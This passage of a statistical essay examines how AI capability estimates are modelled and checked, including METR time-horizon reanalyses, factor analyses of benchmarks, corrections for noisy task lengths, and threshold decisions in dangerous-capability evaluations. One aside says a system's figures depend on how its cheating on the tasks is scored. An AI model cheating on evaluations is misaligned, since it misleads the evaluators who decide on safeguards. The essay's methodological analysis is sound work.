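| It will pass a new kind of task | A whole family of tasks |
| The model holds for a new benchmark | All scores on a benchmark |
| The model holds for a new system | All results of a system |
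| The model holds for next year's systems | All systems released after some date |

*Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh, 2018) shows that WAIC has two versions. The conditional version approximates leaving out one response, while the marginal version approximates leaving out a whole cluster, such as everything one person answered. Users of common Bayesian programs, including Stan, typically get the conditional version without choosing it.

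In one example, Merkle and colleagues use 316 people's answers to 24 questions about verbal aggression. They compare five Rasch models that differ only in whether they use each person's sex and score on a separate anger test. The conditional criteria hardly distinguished the five models, but the marginal criteria clearly favoured those with the anger score. This is probably because a person's other 23 answers already show how aggressive they are, so the anger score helps mainly with people whose answers aren't in the data. In another example, with aptitude tests, the models ranked best by one version of a related criterion were ranked worst by the other. Merkle and colleagues recommend the marginal version as the default.

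Holding out whole systems can still be too easy a test if those systems resemble the fitted ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares methods that use other systems' results to estimate a system's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. When the methods were fitted to the weaker half or the weakest 70% of systems and tested on the top 30%, all but one did worse than the plain average on a random sample of questions, and the exception was one of the weaker methods in the ordinary setting. Evaluators usually want estimates for systems stronger than any they have tested, so a random split would have given them false confidence in these methods.

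Counting held-out predictions can also overstate the evidence. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) makes 2,025 leave-one-out predictions of points on 117 curves that relate quality to a resource. Points on one curve share noise, so the paper calculates its uncertainty from the 117 curves rather than the 2,025 predictions. Forecasts beyond the end of a curve were less precise than predictions between known points.

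### Ranking models is not the same as checking them

Held-out scores only rank the candidate models, as the WAIC comparison on GAIA does. If one candidate for the ten-task data gives every attempt a 50% chance of success and the other gives 60%, the first has a log score about 2 points better, though neither could plausibly produce ten tasks that are each always passed or always failed. A simple baseline helps to put a score in context. Always predicting the overall pass rate *q* gives an average Brier score of *q*(1−*q*), or 0.25 when half the attempts pass.

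A model with a known flaw can also predict well. Merkle and colleagues point out that in small data sets the best predictor tends to be simpler than the process that generated the data, because estimates of the true model's extra quantities are too noisy. A good held-out score therefore supports using a model for the kind of prediction tested, but it isn't evidence that the model's description of ability is correct.

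### Four growth curves for METR's data

The 2026 LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that comparing scores can settle little about the future. It reanalyses the data behind METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more tasks. The newest system in the analysis is GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

The reanalysis fits all the systems and tasks together in a two-parameter item response model. In simplified notation, the difficulty of task *i* and the ability of system *j* are

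$$d_i = \alpha + \kappa \ln t_i + u_i, \qquad \theta_j = f(\text{release date}_j) + v_j$$

Here *t* is the time people need for the task, *u* is how much harder the task is for AI systems than its length suggests, and *v* is how far a system lies above or below the growth curve *f*. METR's own method has no *u* and fits the trend separately, after estimating the horizons.

The post's author tried four shapes for *f*. The best and worst differed by at most about 6 points of ELPD-LOO, and all had a Brier score of about 0.067. Their average forecasts for when the 50% horizon will reach two lengths, with 95% intervals, were very different:

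| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (constant doubling time) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

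The post links the 125-year threshold to an AI Futures group forecast of when AI could automate coding. Under the linear curve, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate. The author warns that all these intervals are too narrow because the reanalysis treats human times as known exactly.

The near-tie is weaker evidence than it appears. If the scores come from leaving out single results, as is usual with Stan, the growth curve could barely affect them. Each system's other results still determine its estimated ability almost regardless of *f*, just as people's other answers made the anger score redundant. A more relevant test would fit the four curves to systems released before some date and score their forecasts for later ones. That might not distinguish the curves either, since they are so similar over the past, but it would at least test the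 part of the model that produces the forecasts.

Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, later added a fifth shape, a straight line with one bend. The bend fit best in early 2024, with a much steeper slope afterwards. He then used stacking, which weights the candidates to make their combined held-out predictions as good as possible. The bent line got 64% of the weight and the straight line got the rest, but he notes that the two lines fit almost equally well. The 64% is a weight for combining predictions, not the probability that growth sped up in 2024.

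Korenblit's other comparison, of models for the individual human times behind each task's length, had a clearer result. A heavy-tailed Student-t distribution of log times scored −1,097.5, compared with −1,164.9 for a log-normal distribution and −1,219.3 for the Weibull distribution that the post's author had suggested. This comparison is more informative because the candidates make different predictions about the recorded human times.

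### Typical tasks and random tasks

According to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for AI systems. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length (one standard deviation of *u*) is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

This makes "the 80% horizon" ambiguous. It can mean the length at which a system has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty ("typical" in the post's terms), or the length at which it passes 80% of tasks drawn at random ("marginal"). At 50% the two agree, because harder and easier tasks cancel out. At 80%, the success rate has less room to rise on easier tasks than to fall on harder ones, so the random-task horizon is shorter. Someone who wants to know how often a system will succeed on work of a given length needs the random-task horizon.

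In the reanalysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a typical-task horizon of 21.1 minutes and a random-task horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR reported about 15 minutes. The author concluded that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long.

The spread in difficulty can't explain so large a gap by itself. If a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and every task has a slope of 1.7, the typical-task 80% horizon is 60 × (1/4)<sup>1/1.7</sup>, or about 27 minutes. Averaging over a bell curve of difficulties with the post's 4.7-fold spread lowers it to about 13 minutes, a twofold gap. Even with extremely steep slopes, the gap would stay below fourfold, well short of the 26-fold gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rest may come from the slopes, which the reanalysis estimates separately for each task. Tasks with shallow slopes, which even much stronger systems sometimes fail, pull the random-task horizon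 down further. If so, the result depends heavily on slopes that are hard to estimate.

METR's Thomas Kwa disputed the comparison in the comments. He considered METR's result closer to the random-task definition because METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length, including unusually hard ones. For a system he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 for random ones. He agreed that the random-task horizon is the one to aim for. The post's author accepted that METR's figure isn't a typical-task horizon, but doubted that it's a random-task horizon either, since METR never averages over differences in difficulty.

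Kwa's argument is persuasive as long as METR's curve fits the pass rates. A curve fitted to pooled attempts averages over the tasks in the data without needing a separate term for their difficulty. The raw results could also test the reanalysis. If its estimate of 0.8 minutes is right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should fail more than a fifth of its attempts at tasks that take people between one and fifteen minutes, allowing for chance variation, whereas METR's curve implies that it fails less than a fifth.

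Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian version. He also used the random-task definition, but his 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice METR's, though mostly within the uncertainty bounds. He suspected that his results differed from the reanalysis because of the tasks whose human time was only estimated. Someone had told him that, among some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The reanalysis counts such errors as real variation in difficulty. Barry handled tasks with estimated times separately from those with measured times, and used only the measured ones to define the horizon.

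Errors of that size could account for much of the 4.7-fold spread among tasks with only an estimated time. But when Korenblit widened the assumed error in those estimates to match Barry's figure, his results changed little. Barry had not yet published his model's details, so readers couldn't check which analysis handles the problem better. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that Bayesian models need more exploration but seem relatively unlikely to move the time horizon estimates outside METR's intervals.

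### One capability or many?

In the LessWrong reanalysis, models with similar scores made different forecasts. Two tests can also disagree about the same data. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tool use, measure something that other benchmarks miss. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 configurations (a system under one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

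For the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than nearly all factors from random data of the same size. The first factor had an eigenvalue (the amount of variation it explains) of 9.53, well above its threshold of 1.79. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only one factor was kept. The result was the same after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date. The economic benchmarks did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, but no criterion supported three.

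The predictive test removed each economic benchmark's scores from the factor analysis in turn. Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five parts, fitted the factors and a regression to four, and predicted the removed benchmark's scores in the fifth. Zhu compared a single index, the average of the other 11 benchmarks, with three factors from the same 11.

The single index explained 77% of the variation in held-out economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the single index reduced the mean squared error on standardised scores by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions improved clearly for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, included zero. The gain was almost the same with only one configuration per base system, which left 89 configurations.

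The choice of regression method mattered more. The three factors did better than the single index with both linear methods, but worse with two methods based on decision trees, by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu had fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance but not the regression method. Ridge regression, a linear method, is a reasonable choice for the main result because it had the lowest error with either set of predictors. Still, the results show only that three factors improve a linear forecast.

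The "leave one benchmark out" test excluded the target benchmark's scores from the factors, but fitted the regression to other configurations' scores on that same benchmark. It therefore shows how well one can fill in a missing score on a benchmark that already has scores for many systems, not how well one can predict scores on a benchmark nobody has run. The other three economic benchmarks also remained among the predictors, and Zhu notes that removing all four at once would be a stricter test.

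The two results are compatible because, with 96 configurations, a factor must be large to pass parallel analysis, while a small but consistent gain in prediction can still be detected. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. A single index therefore leaves out information, but that information isn't specifically economic. A developer who claims that a new benchmark measures a separate capability needs the structural test, while a buyer who wants to estimate a missing score needs the predictive one. Neither test measures how well systems do real professional work, which requires results from outside the leaderboard.

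### When several models fit equally well

The safest default is to report every model that fits about equally well, which takes little extra work. If all of them put a system on the same side of a threshold, the choice of model doesn't affect a decision based on that threshold. If they don't, the range of estimates shows how much the answer depends on an assumption that can't be settled from the data so far.

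Averaging the models is useful when someone needs a single forecast, but it requires choosing weights. Stacking sets the weights from held-out scores, which carry little information when the candidates are nearly tied. The LessWrong author instead chose weights by personal judgement for an illustrative average, with half on the quadratic curve and half on the power law. This put the 125-year horizon, at 80% success on random tasks, at around April 2031. The saturating curve almost never reaches that horizon, so giving it any weight would make the average date meaningless. An averaged probability of reaching the horizon by a given year can include all four curves.

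Neither approach fixes a forecast that goes far beyond the data. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) defines ELPD as a measure of performance on new data from the same process and does not consider shifts in the data. At 2,000 working hours a year, 125 years of work is more than 8,000 times the length of the longest task in METR's suite. If all the candidate curves were wrong at that length, their average would be wrong too. An analyst can reasonably decline to give a date for such a threshold and report only the range of task lengths over which the curves have been tested.

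## METR's time horizon under alternative statistical models

METR ran this kind of comparison on its own headline number in March 2026. It had just found a mistake in its software and wanted to know whether other parts of the analysis mattered as much. It refitted the same results in eleven other ways, altered the task lengths, and dropped some of the tasks. Most of its examples use Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% time horizon, 11 hours and 59 minutes. This estimate also depended the most on the analysis, because the system was close to the limit of what the suite could measure.

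### How METR fits the curve

The suite's 230 or so tasks, each of which a system usually attempts eight times, come in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. For each system separately, METR finds the horizon *h* and slope *b* that maximise

$$\sum_t w_t\big[s_t\ln p_t+(1-s_t)\ln(1-p_t)\big]$$

Here *s* is the share of attempts at task *t* that the system passed, and *p* is the chance of success given by the time-horizon formula. The weight *w* is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. In a family of 16 tasks, each task has a weight of one quarter, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between treating similar tasks as independent and counting each family only once.

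METR also bootstraps each system separately to get its intervals, and recalculates the weights for every sample. But the systems all take the same tasks, so their estimates share some of the error. In a January 2026 note on the metric's limits, METR therefore says that comparisons between two systems are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. It adds that the difference between a system 10% above the previous best and one 20% above it still means very little.

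### A penalty on the slope

Until 3 March 2026, the software maximised a different quantity:

$$C\times(\text{weighted log-likelihood})-b^2,\qquad C=10$$

The second term penalises steep slopes. Statisticians use this technique, called regularisation, to stop estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that a task's length has no effect on success. METR found no good reason for this and has since set *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

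Suppose that a strong system passes 70% of three-hour tasks and that the fitted curve goes through this point. With a slope of 1, the 50% horizon is 7 hours. With a flatter slope of 0.6, the curve falls more slowly, so the 50% horizon lengthens to 12.3 hours, but the 80% horizon shortens from 105 minutes to 73. A weak system that passes 30% of three-minute tasks reaches 50% only on shorter tasks, so flattening the curve shortens its 50% horizon from 77 seconds to 44.

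The penalty therefore made strong systems look stronger and weak ones weaker, which slightly exaggerated the growth between them. Removing it cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is less than six weeks of growth if horizons double every four months. Earlier systems' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons changed more.

### Failures on very easy tasks

Even without the penalty, the curve fits badly for very short tasks, where it predicts almost certain success but real systems occasionally fail.

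Suppose a system passes nine out of ten attempts at easy tasks. If the curve predicts 99.9% success, these ten results lower the log-likelihood by 6.9, nearly all of it from the one failure. If the curve predicts 90%, they lower it by 3.3. A flatter curve makes less confident predictions about easy tasks, so a few such failures can flatten the whole fitted curve, even if it then describes the longer tasks less well.

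METR demonstrated the problem by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although a capability estimate shouldn't fall when the results are strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Those figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9. Among the systems METR tested, only Claude Opus 4.6 had a substantial drop in its 50% horizon, probably because the suite has too few long tasks to constrain the right-hand side of its curve.

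The same distortion affects how people read the published figures. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that 27 minutes was about the same as for older systems and concluded that the new model was mainly better at longer tasks. But METR's fit still included the penalty, and the two figures imply a slope of just under 0.6. With a slope of 1 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have been 72 minutes. Some of the contrast between the model's gains on long and short tasks may therefore come from the fit.

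In its January note, METR had already warned that the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. METR says a more flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer would be better, but the suite has too few tasks to support many more parameters. A more complex fit would also be slow, because METR's calculations involve about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the intervals.

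A 99% horizon can't feasibly be measured. METR estimates that measuring one would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could succeed on more than 98% of them, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

### Eleven other fits

METR's alternatives reduce the influence of easy tasks in different ways:

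| Alternative | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Common slope | All systems share one slope |
| Reliability ceiling | Multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995 |
| Beta-binomial | Adds correlation between attempts at the same task, along with the ceiling |
| Cauchy curve | Approaches 100% much more slowly on short tasks |
| Weibull curve | Treats failure like the breakdown of a machine |
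| Least squares (two versions) | Minimises squared errors in success rates, with the logistic or the Cauchy curve |
| Local and step-like fits (four versions) | Assume no particular formula for the curve |

The ceiling keeps every predicted success probability at or below 99.5%, so a single failure lowers the log-likelihood by at most 5.3 units. Under the ordinary curve, a failure on a one-second task would lower it by 10.7 units for a system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1. METR took the 99.5% figure from research on how often people fail trivial tasks, and says it didn't consider the exact value carefully.

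The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. Gus Hamilton had already fitted it to METR's data. It gives the chance of success as

$$P(\text{pass})=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

where λ sets the time scale and *k* says whether the risk of failure changes as the work goes on. With *k* = 1, every minute is equally risky. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a *k* of about 0.5, which would halve the risk per minute between the first hour and the fourth. That needn't mean the system becomes more reliable as it works. A mixture of tasks that it finds easy and tasks that it finds hard can produce the same curve, even if the risk within each task is constant. Ududec's chain of steps leads to the same formula if one leaves out his terms for individual tasks.

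Across the reasonable fits, Claude Opus 4.6's highest 50% horizon is about 1.5 times its lowest, and its highest 80% horizon is about twice its lowest. Other systems' estimates generally vary less. Compared with the standard curve, the alternatives lower recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The beta-binomial version tests only weak clumping of outcomes, because METR fixed the correlation between attempts at the same task at 0.1. At that correlation, eight attempts at a task with an even chance of success would all have the same outcome only about 5% of the time. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new estimates, reports much stronger clumping. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results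 on the rest. It would take a correlation of around 0.7 to produce that many all-or-nothing tasks. METR's result is therefore weak evidence of how realistic clumping would affect the horizon.

None of the eleven fits gives each task its own difficulty either, so they leave out variation that could explain Ududec's groups of systems with correlated residuals. METR considered adding task difficulties too large a change for the March note. Nguyen and Fithian made a version of this change in October 2026, with 228 tasks and 26 systems, and their horizons predicted held-out results better on several scoring rules. They also found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

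### Predicting unfamiliar families

To compare the fits, METR left out all of one system's attempts at one family of tasks, refitted the curve to that system's other results, and predicted the results it had left out. It repeated this for every family and system.

The common slope predicted best, by both squared error and log score. The standard curve, the Weibull curve, one of the local fits and most of the other logistic versions were about equally good. METR concludes that the noise from estimating a slope for each system outweighs the benefit. METR had originally made the mistake of pulling the slopes towards zero. In a related test, predictions kept improving as it pulled them more strongly towards their average instead.

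For Claude Opus 4.6, the common slope implies a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below the published figure. This is one of the lower estimates, but it comes from the curve with the best predictions, which is a good reason to take it seriously. However, the prediction scores average over many systems and over tasks that mostly take people much less than a day, so they don't focus on the part of the curve that matters for this system. Even after METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. A curve could predict the other 200 tasks well and still be wrong about those. Other systems also largely determine the common slope, so it would be wrong for Claude Opus 4.6 if the newest systems' success rates do fall more gradually with task length.

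### Errors in the task lengths

The standard fit treats every task length as exact, but most are geometric means of a few people's times on successful attempts, and the rest are estimates.

METR used tasks with more than one successful human time, or with both a human time and an earlier estimate, to measure the errors in its task lengths. About 80% of single human times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging human times reduces their error, and METR's error model implies that with four successful people per task, 80% of the averages are within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length.

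Estimates of task length can also contradict each other. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* discusses a task the contributor supplied to HCAST, METR's collection of longer software tasks. METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one, and the contributor distrusts these lengths.

Random errors of this kind don't cancel out. The longest recorded task lengths are more likely than others to be overestimates. If a system passes a task recorded as 20 hours that actually takes 10, its 50% horizon comes out too long. When a three-hour task is recorded as 30 minutes, systems fail it where the curve predicts success, which shortens their 80% horizon.

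The first of METR's two corrections lowered every task length above eight hours to exactly eight. METR chose eight because it had good reason to think that several tasks really take at least that long. This cut recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, but some horizons stayed above eight hours, which suggests that a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths are not the main reason for the long horizons.

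The second correction, called SIMEX, is short for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Add random errors to the recorded lengths and refit the curve. METR did this with 200 altered data sets at each of several noise levels. Call the level λ (unrelated to the λ in the Weibull formula), with λ = 1 for as much extra variance as the data probably already contain.
2. Fit a smooth relationship between the noise level and the horizon. METR used

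$$\frac{\text{horizon at }\lambda}{\text{observed horizon}}=e^{\beta\lambda}$$

3. Follow the relationship back to λ = −1, where the errors would be gone. The adjusted horizon is the observed one times *e*<sup>−β</sup>.

With the standard curve, this gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, a 36% reduction. The table shows METR's adjusted 50% horizons for four curves. Every figure in the first column except the top one is calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

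| Curve | Unadjusted | Adjusted for noise | Adjusted, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Reliability ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Common slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

The highest estimate is more than 40% above the lowest before the adjustment and 15% above it afterwards. The common-slope estimate hardly changes, probably because errors in the task lengths raise the other estimates largely by flattening the slope, and a slope shared by all the systems is harder to flatten.

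The adjusted figures are less exact than they look. SIMEX measures how the estimates change when noise increases, and its correction is only valid if the same pattern holds when noise decreases. The measured changes also vary a lot. With λ = 1, the 95% range for the change in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from no change to an increase of 150%. METR therefore can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%, which corresponds to a horizon between about 5 and 12 hours. For systems before Claude Opus 4.5, the adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizon.

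### What counts as the human time

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates task lengths, and correcting this would make the horizons longer. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and a fourth gives up after 6. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2 hours 53 minutes. If the fourth person would have needed at least 6 hours, the geometric mean of all four times is at least 3 hours 28 minutes. METR says it excludes failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

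*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, estimated that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people was more serious, and moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

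Other conventions have smaller but noticeable effects. According to METR's January note, using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human times by about 25%, while timing faster engineers, such as those at AI companies, would lower them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of its authors' peers. If those people are unusually fast or slow, every system's horizon is off in the same direction, and fitting a different curve can't correct the error.

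The growth rate is much less sensitive. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the task lengths by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length could change it. This could happen if METR used stronger people for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test that without data METR hasn't released. The January note reports a similar concern from METR's Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, so if those estimates are systematically wrong, METR could have misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025.

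### Results on private tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, with solutions online. If a system had trained on them, its estimated horizon would be too long. METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this fall came from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. METR's suite contains five of these tasks, all public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0 and 50% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three of those four and 86% at the other.

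Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the system had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, such as a program's speed, and Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at this kind of work in general. If so, the passes are genuine, and the private tasks alone understate what the system can do. Either way, a handful of tasks can move the estimate as much as the largest correction to the statistical model, as the six failed cybersecurity-heavy tasks may have done for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

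This is why METR considers the sample of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The bootstrap accounts only for chance differences between tasks of the same general kind, not for how results would change with other kinds of work. METR's January note reports that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the systems perceive images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether a system would succeed, though the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. The note's author, who was also a main author on the original time-horizon paper, doesn't know why.

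### Longer tasks and newer systems

By February 2026, METR was reporting that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at "at least 16 hours", with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. No task in it takes people more than 30 hours, so little stops the curve from crossing 50% almost anywhere beyond that. (METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol have a separate problem, because they depend on how one scores its cheating.)

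METR published a larger update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes a section of robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when benchmarks grow to include longer tasks.

METR's update added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, systems had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't judge any of the designs useful.

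The only available figure for a leading system is third-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon would exceed the longest task in the previous suite, so the estimate depends heavily on the new tasks and on how well METR estimated their lengths. If those lengths had a systematic error of the size ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon could be from about 17 to 92 hours.

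### Inside the intervals, but mostly in one direction

METR concluded in March that reasonable alternatives generally give estimates inside its published intervals. Those intervals are so wide that this isn't a demanding standard. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The lowest estimate in the table above, 5 hours 9 minutes, combines a different curve, a correction for noise and the removal of the public tasks, and it is still roughly at the lower end of the interval.

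The bootstrap also can't correct a bias in the curve or the recorded lengths. If such a bias overstates the horizons of strong systems, the whole interval is too high. For instance, if the 36% noise correction were right, the interval would be roughly 3 to 42 hours instead of 5 to 66.

Most of METR's changes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but they aren't independent evidence because they partly correct the same fault. For Claude Opus 4.6, the common slope alone lowers the estimate by about 30%, and the noise correction alone lowers it by 36%. If these effects were independent, applying both changes would give about 5 hours 20 minutes. METR's result with both is 7 hours 51 minutes, close to what either gives alone.

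METR also didn't test the treatment of failed human attempts, which changes the estimates in the opposite direction. If ErnestScribbler's increase of 28 to 47% applied in full to Claude Opus 4.6 after the noise correction, its horizon would be between about 9 hours 45 minutes and 11 hours 15 minutes. The two corrections may also overlap, so this range is only a rough guide. The evidence favours a horizon below 12 hours on this suite, but how far below is very uncertain.

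With a doubling time of four months, a 36% cut in one system's horizon equals only about two and a half months of growth. But it could determine whether a system has reached a fixed threshold, such as an eight-hour horizon at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 is above that threshold on the published figure and slightly above it with a common slope, but below it on private tasks alone or after the noise correction. To keep the analyst's choices from deciding the outcome, the developer would have to specify the tasks, the curve and the treatment of human times before testing the system.

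## Checking models of dangerous-capability evaluations

Developers and governments use some capability estimates to decide whether a system is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The statistical models behind these estimates are harder to check than those behind ordinary benchmark scores, partly because the tasks are few and expensive. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a system reads or writes) for each attempt at the simulated network attack in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Evaluators also care most about the hardest tasks, where successes are rare and little data constrains the model. Underestimating a dangerous system and releasing it without safeguards may also do far more harm than overestimating a harmless one and restricting it.

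When successes are rare, a statistical model's assumptions can affect its estimates more than the data do. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at each of 100 dangerous tasks and fails all 1,000. An evaluator may want to know the highest success rate among these tasks, because an attacker needs only one that works. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* has a method for such worst-case questions that estimates a separate success rate for each task, starting from a Beta prior, and treats the tasks as independent. With flat priors, the 1,000 failures still give a posterior median of 36% for the highest success rate.

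Most of that 36% comes from the priors, under which a 90% success rate is as plausible as a 1% rate on every task. A predictive check reveals the problem, because data simulated from the fitted model contain about 83 successes on average, while the real data contain none.

Fitting a hierarchical model to all the tasks together would show that success is rare and give a much lower worst-case estimate. But that estimate would rely on no task being very different from the rest, and an evaluator looking for a single dangerous exception can't assume that. The data can't rule out an exception either, because a system with a true success rate of 10% on one task would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

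### A threshold at 20%

A poorly fitting curve can reverse a decision. In the earlier example with four task lengths, the fitted curve gave the system a 25% chance of success on 270-minute tasks, but the system passed only 6 of its 40 attempts (15%, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 29% if the attempts are independent). Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards once the success rate on such tasks reaches 20%. It would add them if it relied on the curve, but not if it relied on the observed pass rate.

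The pass rate may not be the better guide, because its interval includes both 20% and 25%, and the curve also uses 120 attempts at shorter tasks. Those extra attempts would be an advantage if the curve had the right shape, but the earlier residuals suggest that it doesn't. The alternative curve with a ceiling of 84% predicts about 15% at 270 minutes, so correcting the visible misfit puts the system below the threshold.

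Even that conclusion is fragile, because the interval would widen to roughly 4 to 42% if the 40 attempts consisted of eight at each of five tasks, with the within-task correlation of 0.3 used earlier. The developer would then need results on additional long tasks, since more short tasks would help only if the curve were correct.

### The probability of having crossed

Luettgau and colleagues argue that a single estimate is a poor basis for a threshold decision. They imagine a threshold of 25% correct answers and point out that few people would consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous. They want developers to use the probability that the true rate is above the threshold, which an analyst can calculate from the posterior distribution.

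This also makes it possible to take the costs of the two errors into account. If *p* is the probability that the system has crossed the threshold, adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where *C* is the cost of each error. If missing a dangerous system is nine times as costly as restricting a harmless one, the developer should add safeguards once the probability exceeds 10%.

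But the probability is only as reliable as the statistical model. In the example, the original curve gives roughly an 83% probability that the success rate on 270-minute tasks is above 20%. Using only the 40 attempts at that length, with a flat prior, gives a probability of 26%. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Add safeguards above | Original curve (83%) | Long tasks only (26%) |
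|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Yes | No |
| Twice as high | 33% | Yes | No |
| Nine times as high | 10% | Yes | Yes |

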